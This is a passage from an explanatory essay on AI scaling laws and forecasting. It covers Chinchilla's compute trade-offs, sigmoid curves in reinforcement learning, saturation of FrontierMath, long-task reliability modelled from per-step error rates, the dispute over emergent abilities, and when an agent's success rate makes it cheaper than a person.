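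Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan's group had advised using most additional compute for larger models, while Hoffmann's group found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. To test this, Hoffmann's group trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as DeepMind had used for Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The loss formula gives 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. With Gopher's ratio of parameters to tokens, DeepMind would have needed about four times the compute to match Chinchilla's loss.

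The table starts from Chinchilla and multiplies compute by ten at each step, dividing the increase equally between model size and training data. The last column converts the loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the correct token.

| Training compute (operations) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above the floor | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
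| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.247 | 1.937 | 14.4% |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.175 | 1.865 | 15.5% |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.124 | 1.814 | 16.3% |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.088 | 1.778 | 16.9% |

Loss falls towards a floor as a power law, with each tenfold increase in training compute removing about 29% of the loss above that floor. The curve isn't a sigmoid, because it has no slow start and no inflection point.

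The limit exists because text is partly unpredictable. After "She named the dog", many names are plausible, and even a perfect predictor would have to spread its probability among them. Nobody can measure E directly, so researchers infer it from the bend in the fitted curve. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, refitted Hoffmann's data and estimated E at about 1.82. Their estimate differs from Hoffmann's by slightly more than the gain from the first hundredfold increase in the table.

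We also can't infer much about how capable a model can become from a floor on its loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a difficult step in a proof, and a better model assigns the correct token a probability of 90% instead of 10%. This improvement lowers average loss by only 0.0002, about 0.3% of the gain from the first tenfold increase in the table. A model very close to the floor could still have a lot of mathematics to learn.

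Recent work has kept the same form but found different constants. In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) modeled loss as an irreducible term plus a power law in compute with an exponent of −0.091, so ten times the compute removes about 19% of the reducible loss. They also found that models of different sizes follow nearly the same path during training when loss is rescaled and progress is measured as a fraction of the run. Combining the two results, they used models with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters to forecast the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model throughout its training, with an error of at most 0.5%.

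The exponent can change as well. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compares an ordinary network with one that developers enlarge partway through training. The enlarged network had a better exponent, so its advantage grew with compute. A better dataset improved test performance by a constant factor. A scaling law therefore describes one way of building models, and a forecaster who extends it assumes that nobody will find a better way.

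### What an equal gain costs

Under Casado's tenfold rule, improvement grows with the logarithm of compute. The rule fits the table if each equal improvement removes the same proportion of the remaining loss, but it underestimates the compute needed if each one lowers the loss by the same absolute amount. On Hoffmann's formula, the first drop of 0.072 takes ten times Chinchilla's compute. A second drop of the same size multiplies that compute by 35, and a third multiplies it by about another 3,500. A fourth is impossible because the loss would by then be only 0.031 above the formula's floor.

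The value of a gain depends on how many people use the model and how much each of them benefits, which compute, error and test scores don't determine. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, like the supplier that sold one support bot to 1,000 firms. An improvement that saves each user $2 a year can pay for itself within a year if it costs $20 million and has 10 million users, or $200 million and has 100 million. Diminishing returns stop investment only when the cost of the next gain rises faster than its total value to users.

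Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model work longer or make more attempts. In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested directly, solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a program that runs Astra with much more computing, solved nine for $1,888. The first seven solutions cost about $5 each and the other two over $900 each, a far steeper increase than Casado's tenfold.

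But in the previous batch of problems, ProofCouncil had solved seven for $3,200. The price of seven correct proofs fell by a factor of nearly 90 between the two batches, although the problems differed and one set may have been easier. Casado's rule covers how expensive each further gain is at any one time, but not how quickly the price of a given level of performance can drop when a new model arrives.

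### A sigmoid in reinforcement learning

After training a model on text, developers usually improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely. The usual measure of progress is the pass rate, which lies between 0 and 1, so a power law that grows without limit cannot describe it.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) finding out what curve does. They trained models mainly on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 for testing. After every 100 training steps the model made 16 attempts at each of the 1,000, and the researchers recorded the average pass rate. They fitted

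R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this is a logistic curve.

Their longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. The fitted curve has a ceiling of 0.645, a midpoint of about 10,900 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.7, which imply the following progress.

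| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,900 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |
| 200,000 | 99% |

Khatri and colleagues also tried a power law that approaches a ceiling, R = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. Fitting it to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 1.0, although the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. Leaving out the data before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the estimate to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. The power law probably fitted poorly because it slows down from the start on a logarithmic axis, whereas the measured pass rate first sped up. Well past the midpoint, the power law and the sigmoid are almost identical, and fitting the power law only to that part of the run gave the right ceiling.

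The forecasts from early data were accurate. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the next 50,000. For Scout, a larger model, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. In a series of smaller runs, curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours predicted the next 8,000. These tests were easier than they sound because, by the fitted constants, each model had already made about 90% of its total gain when the forecast began. Predicting the ceiling from the first fifth of the gain would be much harder.

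*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) explains why short runs reveal so little. For Khatri's formula, the gain in pass rate per unit of ln C is

B × (R − R₀) × (A − R) / (A − R₀).

The curve's slope against log compute is small near the start and near the ceiling, and largest halfway between. From a quarter to three quarters of the total gain, the slope varies by only 25%, so the curve looks like a straight line. In the 100,000-hour run, that stretch lasted from about 5,700 to 20,800 GPU-hours. An analyst with data from only that stretch would have had good reason to draw a straight line with no ceiling.

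In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave mathematical reasons why either a sigmoid or a straight line in log compute can approximate progress in reinforcement learning. The curves they fitted to their own runs predicted later performance better for some mixes of training problems and some test subjects than for others. Whether performance rose or fell also depended on the measure. On most of their mathematics tests, training raised the share of problems that a model solved at the first attempt but lowered the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts.

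The ceiling on reinforcement learning also depends on the training setup and the model's size. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, calculating the network's last layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Either allowing longer answers or using more problems in each training step raised the ceiling of their best combination of methods from 0.61 to 0.645. The larger model, Scout, had a ceiling of 0.71 and overtook the smaller model's best performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Repeated runs differed by up to about 0.02, so most of these gains are larger than chance would explain.

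Some of the improvements slowed learning at first, so a developer who compared methods only in short runs would have rejected them. Other methods seemed to work well at first and then broke down. One based on DeepSeek's published approach became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when the model's answers grew so long that the system had to cut many of them off. A sigmoid cannot predict such a decline because the curve only rises. The accurate forecasts all came from methods that stayed stable.

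### Scores with a maximum

A percentage score flattens near 100% even while a system keeps improving, as in the earlier example of halving failure rates. How soon the score flattens depends on the test's difficulty. Suppose models' ability rises by ten points a year, and each model solves every problem whose difficulty is below its ability. In each of two tests, problem difficulty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, centred on 50 for the easier test and 90 for the harder one.

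| Year | Ability | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 2.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 40 | 15.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 50 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 60 | 84.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 70 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 80 | 99.9% | 15.9% |

Scores on the easier test follow a textbook S-curve, and the choice of problems alone determines the curve's ceiling and inflection point. The score rises only two points in year 5, and the rise would have been similarly small if ability had barely improved. A saturated test is therefore not evidence for or against Casado's view that everything is a sigmoid.

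FrontierMath Tier 4 followed much the same course. Epoch AI commissioned the problems from mathematicians, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, who spent weeks developing each one. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025, and that Epoch AI had warned that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. GPT-5 Pro then scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI reported scores of 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

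| Model | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | Original | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrected | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |

The large step in the middle partly reflects changes to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 the group corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. Because of the errors, a model that reasoned perfectly might have scored well below 100% on the original version. The first and last scores therefore come from slightly different tests, but changes to 19 problems can't account for most of the rise from 5% to 97.6%.

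OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original Tier 4 problems, but this doesn't seem to have given GPT-5.2 Pro or GPT-5.4 Pro an unfair advantage. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of those it couldn't, and the pattern was similar for GPT-5.4 Pro.

The corrected test has 41 private problems, so Astra's score means that it missed one, and a later model can improve by one problem at most. Astra had also solved the last problem still unsolved by any AI, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 99.9% and 100% on two other tests, which can therefore no longer measure progress. The model scored only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, so that test can still measure improvement.

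*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) introduced a harder mathematics test in September 2026, made up of 68 significant problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved by August 2026. A model has to produce a proof that a computer can check, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and four other models solved none. The run cost about $20,000. Further attempts with larger budgets brought the total to five problems and the cost to more than $220,000, most of it spent on attempts that failed. Astra is therefore at the top of one mathematical S-curve and the bottom of another, as in year 4 of the example.

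A score that levels off below the maximum can be informative. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on the three easier tiers. The model solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% in at least one of the 32. Each doubling in the number of runs added less than the one before, from 5.4 percentage points at first to 1.5 at the end. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 would stay below 50% with more runs, and that all the models it had tested would together stay below 70%. To check, it gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each of ten unsolved problems, and GPT-5 solved none of them.

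That was a reasonable estimate of the ceiling for particular models. Epoch AI did not apply it to AI in general, and the same article projected that a single model would score 70% in the first half of 2026. Forecasters go wrong when they see a fixed model stop improving with more attempts and infer that its successors will stop at the same level.

Combining tests of different difficulty postpones saturation. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 166 in Epoch AI's combined index, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162. In the separate software results, Fable 5.1 is ahead of Astra, a difference that the saturated mathematics test could not have shown.

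### From loss to scores

Developers would like to predict scores before paying for a large training run. Some researchers first forecast the loss, then use smaller models to estimate the corresponding score. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported success with this approach. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, larger models did worse, or scores rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or improved suddenly after a long flat stretch.

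Small choices could also reverse a conclusion. To compare two sets of training data, researchers measure the loss of models trained on each set, using some common text. When Lourie and colleagues changed that common text from web text to computer code, a different training set looked better for one question-answering task. They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found that three had clearly different trends in each study, although both studies had trained models on some of the same data.

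The 39% comes from one collection of tasks and models, so it is not a general success rate for forecasts, and Lourie and colleagues allow that better methods might overcome the problem. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports better results from predicting accuracy directly from compute. A power law fitted to smaller runs predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of less than three percentage points. But the fit used only runs that scored at least five points above chance, which excludes the flat stretch before a sudden improvement, where forecasts are most likely to fail.

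A more flexible method than fitting a logistic curve can predict test scores more accurately. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), logistic curves mispredicted models' accuracy on 66 tasks by an average of 3.56 percentage points, while a neural network trained on the histories of other models was off by 1.99. Keeping the training data constant also helps. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites research in which models with the same loss had similar abilities if they had learned from the same data, even when their size and design differed. Developers often change their data, so models from different companies, or released years apart, rarely meet this condition.

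Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, related test scores directly to training compute, without using loss. To estimate how well the best models do at each level of compute, they collected scores for about 7,000 models and, for each of six tests, drew a boundary that 98% of models should fall below. A sigmoid in log compute described this boundary well. At 10²⁴ operations, the boundary was 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

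They then checked whether a boundary drawn from one period's models held for those released in the next few months. It held on four tests, where the share of new models below it stayed within two percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, however, too many new models scored above the boundary, because developers kept finding ways to get more out of the same training compute. A forecaster who relied on compute alone would have underestimated progress there. The researchers tested only new models whose training compute fell within the range of earlier ones, so their results don't show that the sigmoids hold for larger models.

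ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) found a similar curve for time spent on a task instead of training compute. Five models worked on 134 long tasks in software, science, mathematics and other fields for 12 hours each, learning from feedback. Progress on single tasks was irregular, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs, but average progress across all tasks was smooth, much as a mixture of separately learned skills can produce a smooth scaling law. Part of the smoothness comes from recording the best result so far, which can't fall.

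They compared four kinds of S-curve with a straight line in the logarithm of time. The S-curves missed the data by between 0.390 and 0.404 points on a 100-point scale, and the line missed by 0.717. The S-curves had three adjustable constants and the line had two, but the difference in error is large enough to favour some kind of S-curve. It is harder to choose among the four S-curves, because their errors differ by at most 0.014 points, and they can disagree about what happens later. The choice hardly matters for short forecasts, since a logistic curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours to within one point for every model.

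### How far the forecasts have been tested

Among forecasting tests on language models, OpenAI's still covers the widest range of compute. According to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company forecast the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It also forecast GPT-4's pass rate on a set of coding problems from runs with at most a thousandth of the compute, though only for problems it had selected as suitable. *Predict before you train* (2026) comes closest among recent tests, but its models learn from particle collisions instead of text. The researchers fitted a loss law to small runs and used it to predict the loss of five larger ones, the largest with 113 times as much compute as any run in the fit.

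The table gives the distance between the largest run used for each fit and the largest run used to test it.

| Source | Forecast | Distance beyond the fit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 report | Loss | at least 10,000 times the compute | Close match |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 report | Coding pass rate | at least 1,000 times the compute | Close match on selected problems |
| *Predict before you train* | Loss, particle physics | up to 113 times the compute | Within 1% |
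| *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* | Loss and test scores | 8 times the compute | One run, on the curve |
| *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* | Test accuracy | up to 6.7 times the compute | Average error under 3 points |
| Bu and colleagues | Loss | about 3 times the compute | Within 0.5% |
| Khatri and colleagues | Pass rate in reinforcement learning | 2 to 2.8 times the compute | Close match |
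| *EdgeBench* | Average task score | 1.8 times the working time | Within 1 point |

Forecasts of loss have stayed accurate over much longer extrapolations than forecasts of test scores or reinforcement learning, most of which have been tested only on extrapolations of less than tenfold. Published successes probably also make forecasts look more reliable than they are, since companies have little reason to report the ones that failed.

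In nearly all these tests, the researchers kept the training method the same and changed only its scale. Forecasters looking several years ahead can't assume the method will stay the same, because developers will change their networks, data and training methods. A fitted law therefore gives a rough idea of what more compute would achieve with present methods. Better methods took models beyond such estimates in the cases of Chinchilla, Khatri and colleagues' rising ceilings, and Zhang and colleagues' mathematics boundary.

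## When smooth improvement produces a sudden change in usefulness

Long tasks are the simplest example of the threshold effects that Labenz raised with Casado. An agent that books a trip has to find the dates, compare flights, fill in forms and pay, and one wrong entry can spoil the booking.

### Chains of steps

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. If mistakes are independent, the agent finishes with probability p^n. An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to about 693 steps. In general, an agent succeeds with probability s on tasks of ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

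The table follows an agent whose error rate per step halves every year.

| Year | Accuracy per step | Steps with an even chance | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 17 | 2% | about 0 |
| 2 | 98% | 34 | 13% | about 0 |
| 3 | 99% | 69 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 138 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 99.75% | 277 | 78% | 8% |
| 6 | 99.875% | 554 | 88% | 29% |

Between years 2 and 4, accuracy on single steps rises by only 1.5 percentage points, while success on 100-step tasks rises from 13% to 61%. The length of task that the agent has a 50% chance of finishing doubles every year throughout.

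The change is less abrupt than it first looks. When mistakes are rare, the chance of success depends almost entirely on the error rate per step multiplied by the number of steps. To go from 10% to 90% success, the error rate has to fall about 22-fold, whatever the length of the task. If the error rate halves every year, this transition takes about four and a half years, and it happens later for longer tasks.

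Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this relation to argue that short tests can make progress seem to slow while the length of the tasks AI can complete grows exponentially. This directly addresses Casado's point about diminishing returns, but the growth in task length, like the growth in tasks per failure, lasts only while the error rate keeps falling by the same proportion.

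### Testing execution on its own

To see whether real models behave like this, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, got every turn right in fewer than half of its trials once the task reached 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the gains did not appear to shrink as size increased, though each family had too few sizes to establish a scaling law.

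Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which the formula does not account for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the model did on turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models did better with a long, correct history, but they still self-conditioned. Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

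In a separate test, the models had to add many numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If mistakes were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to 99.99% accuracy per number and Claude's to 99.95%. A test of single additions would need thousands of questions to distinguish these two models, even though GPT-5 could handle a list five times as long.

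The task is artificial. Real agents choose among many possible actions, and they can sometimes undo a mistake, a possibility the scoring ignored. A model can also add numbers in groups, so adding 2,176 numbers doesn't necessarily take 2,176 sequential steps.

Later experiments suggest the weak point is keeping track of a task rather than doing each step. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used the same sizes of Qwen3 and had the models write down a counter and read it back at every step. Extra blocks of text in the prompt harmed the counter far more than they harmed the work on each item.

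A step can also become harder simply because the task is longer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next. The 24-step chains were copies of the first half of the 48-step chains. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task stopped there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, also did worse on the same steps in a longer task. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to cause most of the drop in the first model and about half of it in the second. Raising the accuracy measured on short tasks to the power of n may therefore overestimate accuracy on long ones.

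### Repair and correlated errors

An agent that can repair its mistakes can complete much longer tasks. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step fixes 90% of its mistakes before they do harm, its effective accuracy rises to 99.9%, and the length of task it has an even chance of completing rises from 69 steps to about 693.

How quickly an agent recovers from a mistake also matters, because an unnoticed mistake can spread. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with assumed figures. An agent has a 3% chance of going wrong at each step, and once it has gone wrong, each further step has a 5% chance of permanently ruining the run. Without repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance of recovering at each step after going wrong, about 60% survive.

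Agents repair a good share of their mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 runs, in which agents fixed 54.8% of their errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, usually within two or three steps. In runs with at least one error, agents completed 60% of tasks if they repaired every error, 18% if they repaired some and 21% if they repaired none. Partial repair brought no visible benefit, as one would expect if a single remaining mistake is enough to spoil a task. The comparison doesn't prove that repair caused the success, since easier tasks probably make both more likely.

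The mistakes that cause a run to fail are much harder to repair. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) studied work across several desktop applications and found that poor decisions went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, with 60% noticed only at the last step. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took over their own failing runs partway through, they rescued fewer than a quarter. Information that could have exposed the mistake was often available. Wang and colleagues had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents, and it found evidence against the original error in 72% of them. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence.

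Correlation between errors can matter as much as their number. Suppose an agent averages 99% accuracy per step. If its mistakes are independent, it finishes 37% of 100-step tasks. If it instead gets a tenth of the steps wrong in one task out of ten and makes no mistakes in the other nine, it finishes 90%, and it would also finish 90% of 1,000-step tasks. We therefore can't tell much about how long a task an agent can complete from its average accuracy per step unless we also know how its mistakes cluster.

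Independent errors have one advantage, which is that voting can remove them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system asked language models for one move at a time and kept asking until one answer led every other by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and faces a single wrong alternative, it wins the vote with probability

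1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At p = 99%, the chance of a perfect million-move solution is practically zero with a required lead of two votes, 34% with three and 99% with four, which requires about four answers per move. The system solved the puzzle without a mistake, using fairly small models. But the method works only if someone divides the work into small steps beforehand and the right answer to each step is the most likely one. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, more votes make that answer more likely to win.

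### Is the failure rate constant?

The steps in most real work are hard to count. Ord (2025) instead measured a task's length by how long it takes a person. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with the task's length, like radioactive decay, and doubling the length would square the success rate.

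Ord tested this on results for 170 tasks in software, security, machine learning and general reasoning from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. His exponential fitted about as well as METR's S-shaped curve, with one adjustable constant instead of two. He took this as a sign that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

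The formula also gives the length of task an agent can handle at higher success rates. The time horizon at 80% success is about a third as long as the horizon at 50%. It falls to a seventh at 90%, 1/69 at 99% and 1/693 at 99.9%. If horizons double every seven months, as METR had found, a user who needs 99% reliability has to wait about three and a half years longer than one who needs only 50%.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that the failure rate is constant. The measured horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%, while a constant rate would make them about three times shorter. Ord dropped the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis of METR's data had used the Weibull curve. On this curve, success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/c)^k),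 where c sets the scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people.

The choice of curve makes a large difference to anyone who needs high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about nine minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies about half a minute. METR's S-shaped curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

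Zhao showed that we can't tell from these curves whether agents become more reliable as a task proceeds. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 10% risk of failure per minute and the other half a constant 1%. The average risk among unfinished runs is 5.5% in the first minute. After half an hour it is only about 1.5%, even though the risk within each task hasn't changed, because most of the risky tasks have already failed.

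Repeated attempts at the same task help separate the two explanations. If tasks differ greatly in difficulty, an agent will tend to succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that the failure rate falls within a task. For five leading models in the older of two datasets, the rate seemed to rise. But this interpretation assumes that the early part of a long task is no harder than a short task, which was not true in Zhao's arithmetic experiment. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems about right.

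### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued over sudden gains in much shorter tasks. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Jason Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities, including multi-step reasoning, seemed to be absent from smaller language models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. They called an ability emergent if models scored no better than chance below a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. If many abilities arrived this way, nobody could forecast them from smaller models.

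In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps came from the choice of measure. Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer and earns a point only if every digit is right. If its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, by the same formula as for a chain of five steps. A chart of accuracy per digit would show steady progress.

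*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) found a similar pattern in real results. Across nineteen models, scores stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, then rose sharply. On one group of problems, the researchers used the weaker models' results to predict how the best five would do at each step. The predictions were accurate for every step except the last, a simple division. Since division is hardly a new ability, the researchers suggested that mistakes had accumulated over the earlier steps.

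Some jumps appear even when performance is measured on a continuous scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that, during training, models' accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level. The probability that a model gave to the right answer and the squared error of its probabilities followed the same pattern, although neither measure has a cut-off between right and wrong. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, and notes that Schaeffer and colleagues had accepted that some discontinuities might be real.

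The meaning of "emergent" has also changed. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a later definition under which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. That definition does not require a sudden change, so two researchers can agree on all the data and still disagree about whether an ability is emergent.

Chance also affects whether and where performance jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained small models many times with the same data and settings but different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made in training. With some seeds, performance jumped at a certain size, and with others it improved steadily. The probability that a model learned the skill could rise smoothly with size even though individual models either learned it or did not. Suppose that probability is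 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% at four successive sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size will probably see a jump, at a size that depends partly on chance. Repeating the full training of large models was too expensive, so the researchers used small models and large ones that they had partly reset.

Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a smoother measure can make many jumps predictable, but those jumps can still matter to users, since a five-digit code doesn't work if only four of its digits are correct.

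### When an agent is worth using

An employer has a different threshold, which depends on costs as well as ability. Let H be the cost of having a person do a task, A the cost of running the agent and V the cost of checking its work. If a person redoes every task that the agent fails, and p is now the agent's success rate on whole tasks, the average cost is A + V + (1 − p)H. The agent is cheaper than the person when

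p > (A + V)/H.

Suppose the person costs $100 and the agent $5. The agent has to succeed more than 50% of the time if a check costs $45, but only more than 20% if a check costs $15. The table applies this to the agent described earlier, working on 100-step tasks.

| Year | Success rate | Saving per task, $45 check | Saving per task, $15 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | −$37 | −$7 |
| 3 | 37% | −$13 | $17 |
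| 4 | 61% | $11 | $41 |
| 5 | 78% | $28 | $58 |

The saving grows smoothly, but a firm that acts on it will switch from never using the agent to using it for every such task. Cheaper checks bring the switch forward by a year.

If checking the agent's work costs $95 or more, even a perfect agent saves nothing when its work is checked. The firm can then save money only by using the work unchecked, and the success rate it needs depends on how much harm a failure does. If each failure costs $10,000, the agent must succeed just over 99% of the time, a rate the agent in the table would not reach until year 10. The same ability could therefore become useful to one firm six or seven years before it is useful to another.

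The 80% that Casado forecast for booking trips may be plenty for an agent that asks before paying, since a traveller can check the dates and price in a minute, but it would be far too low for an agent that pays without asking.

There is little direct evidence on how much work checking takes. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 AI systems in use, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. In a comparison they also cite, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases but only 29.6% of another's to reach the same 76% reliability, even though the systems' accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. In another experiment they cite, 36 participants who oversaw a coding agent were confident in their checks but missed hidden defects. The formula leaves out the harm from undetected failures, so the real threshold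 is higher than the formula gives.

Adoption across a whole economy can still be gradual. Firms pay different wages, face different risks and check work in different ways, so AI becomes worth using at different times for different firms. A sudden change is more likely if something lowers the cost of checking for everyone at once. Mathematics may be an example, because a computer can check a formal proof cheaply, so an AI that usually fails can still be worth running for its occasional successes.

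### Finding the threshold in advance

When a jump comes from measuring success on whole tasks instead of single steps, forecasters can estimate its timing from the smooth improvement in accuracy per step and the number of steps that have to succeed. This takes a lot of data when accuracy is high. Over 1,000 test steps, an agent with 99.9% accuracy makes one mistake on average and an agent with 99.8% makes two, so luck could easily reverse their order. Yet at a 50% success rate, the first agent can finish tasks about twice as long as the second can. Forecasters also need to measure accuracy on tasks close to the length they care about, and to find out how many mistakes the agent repairs.

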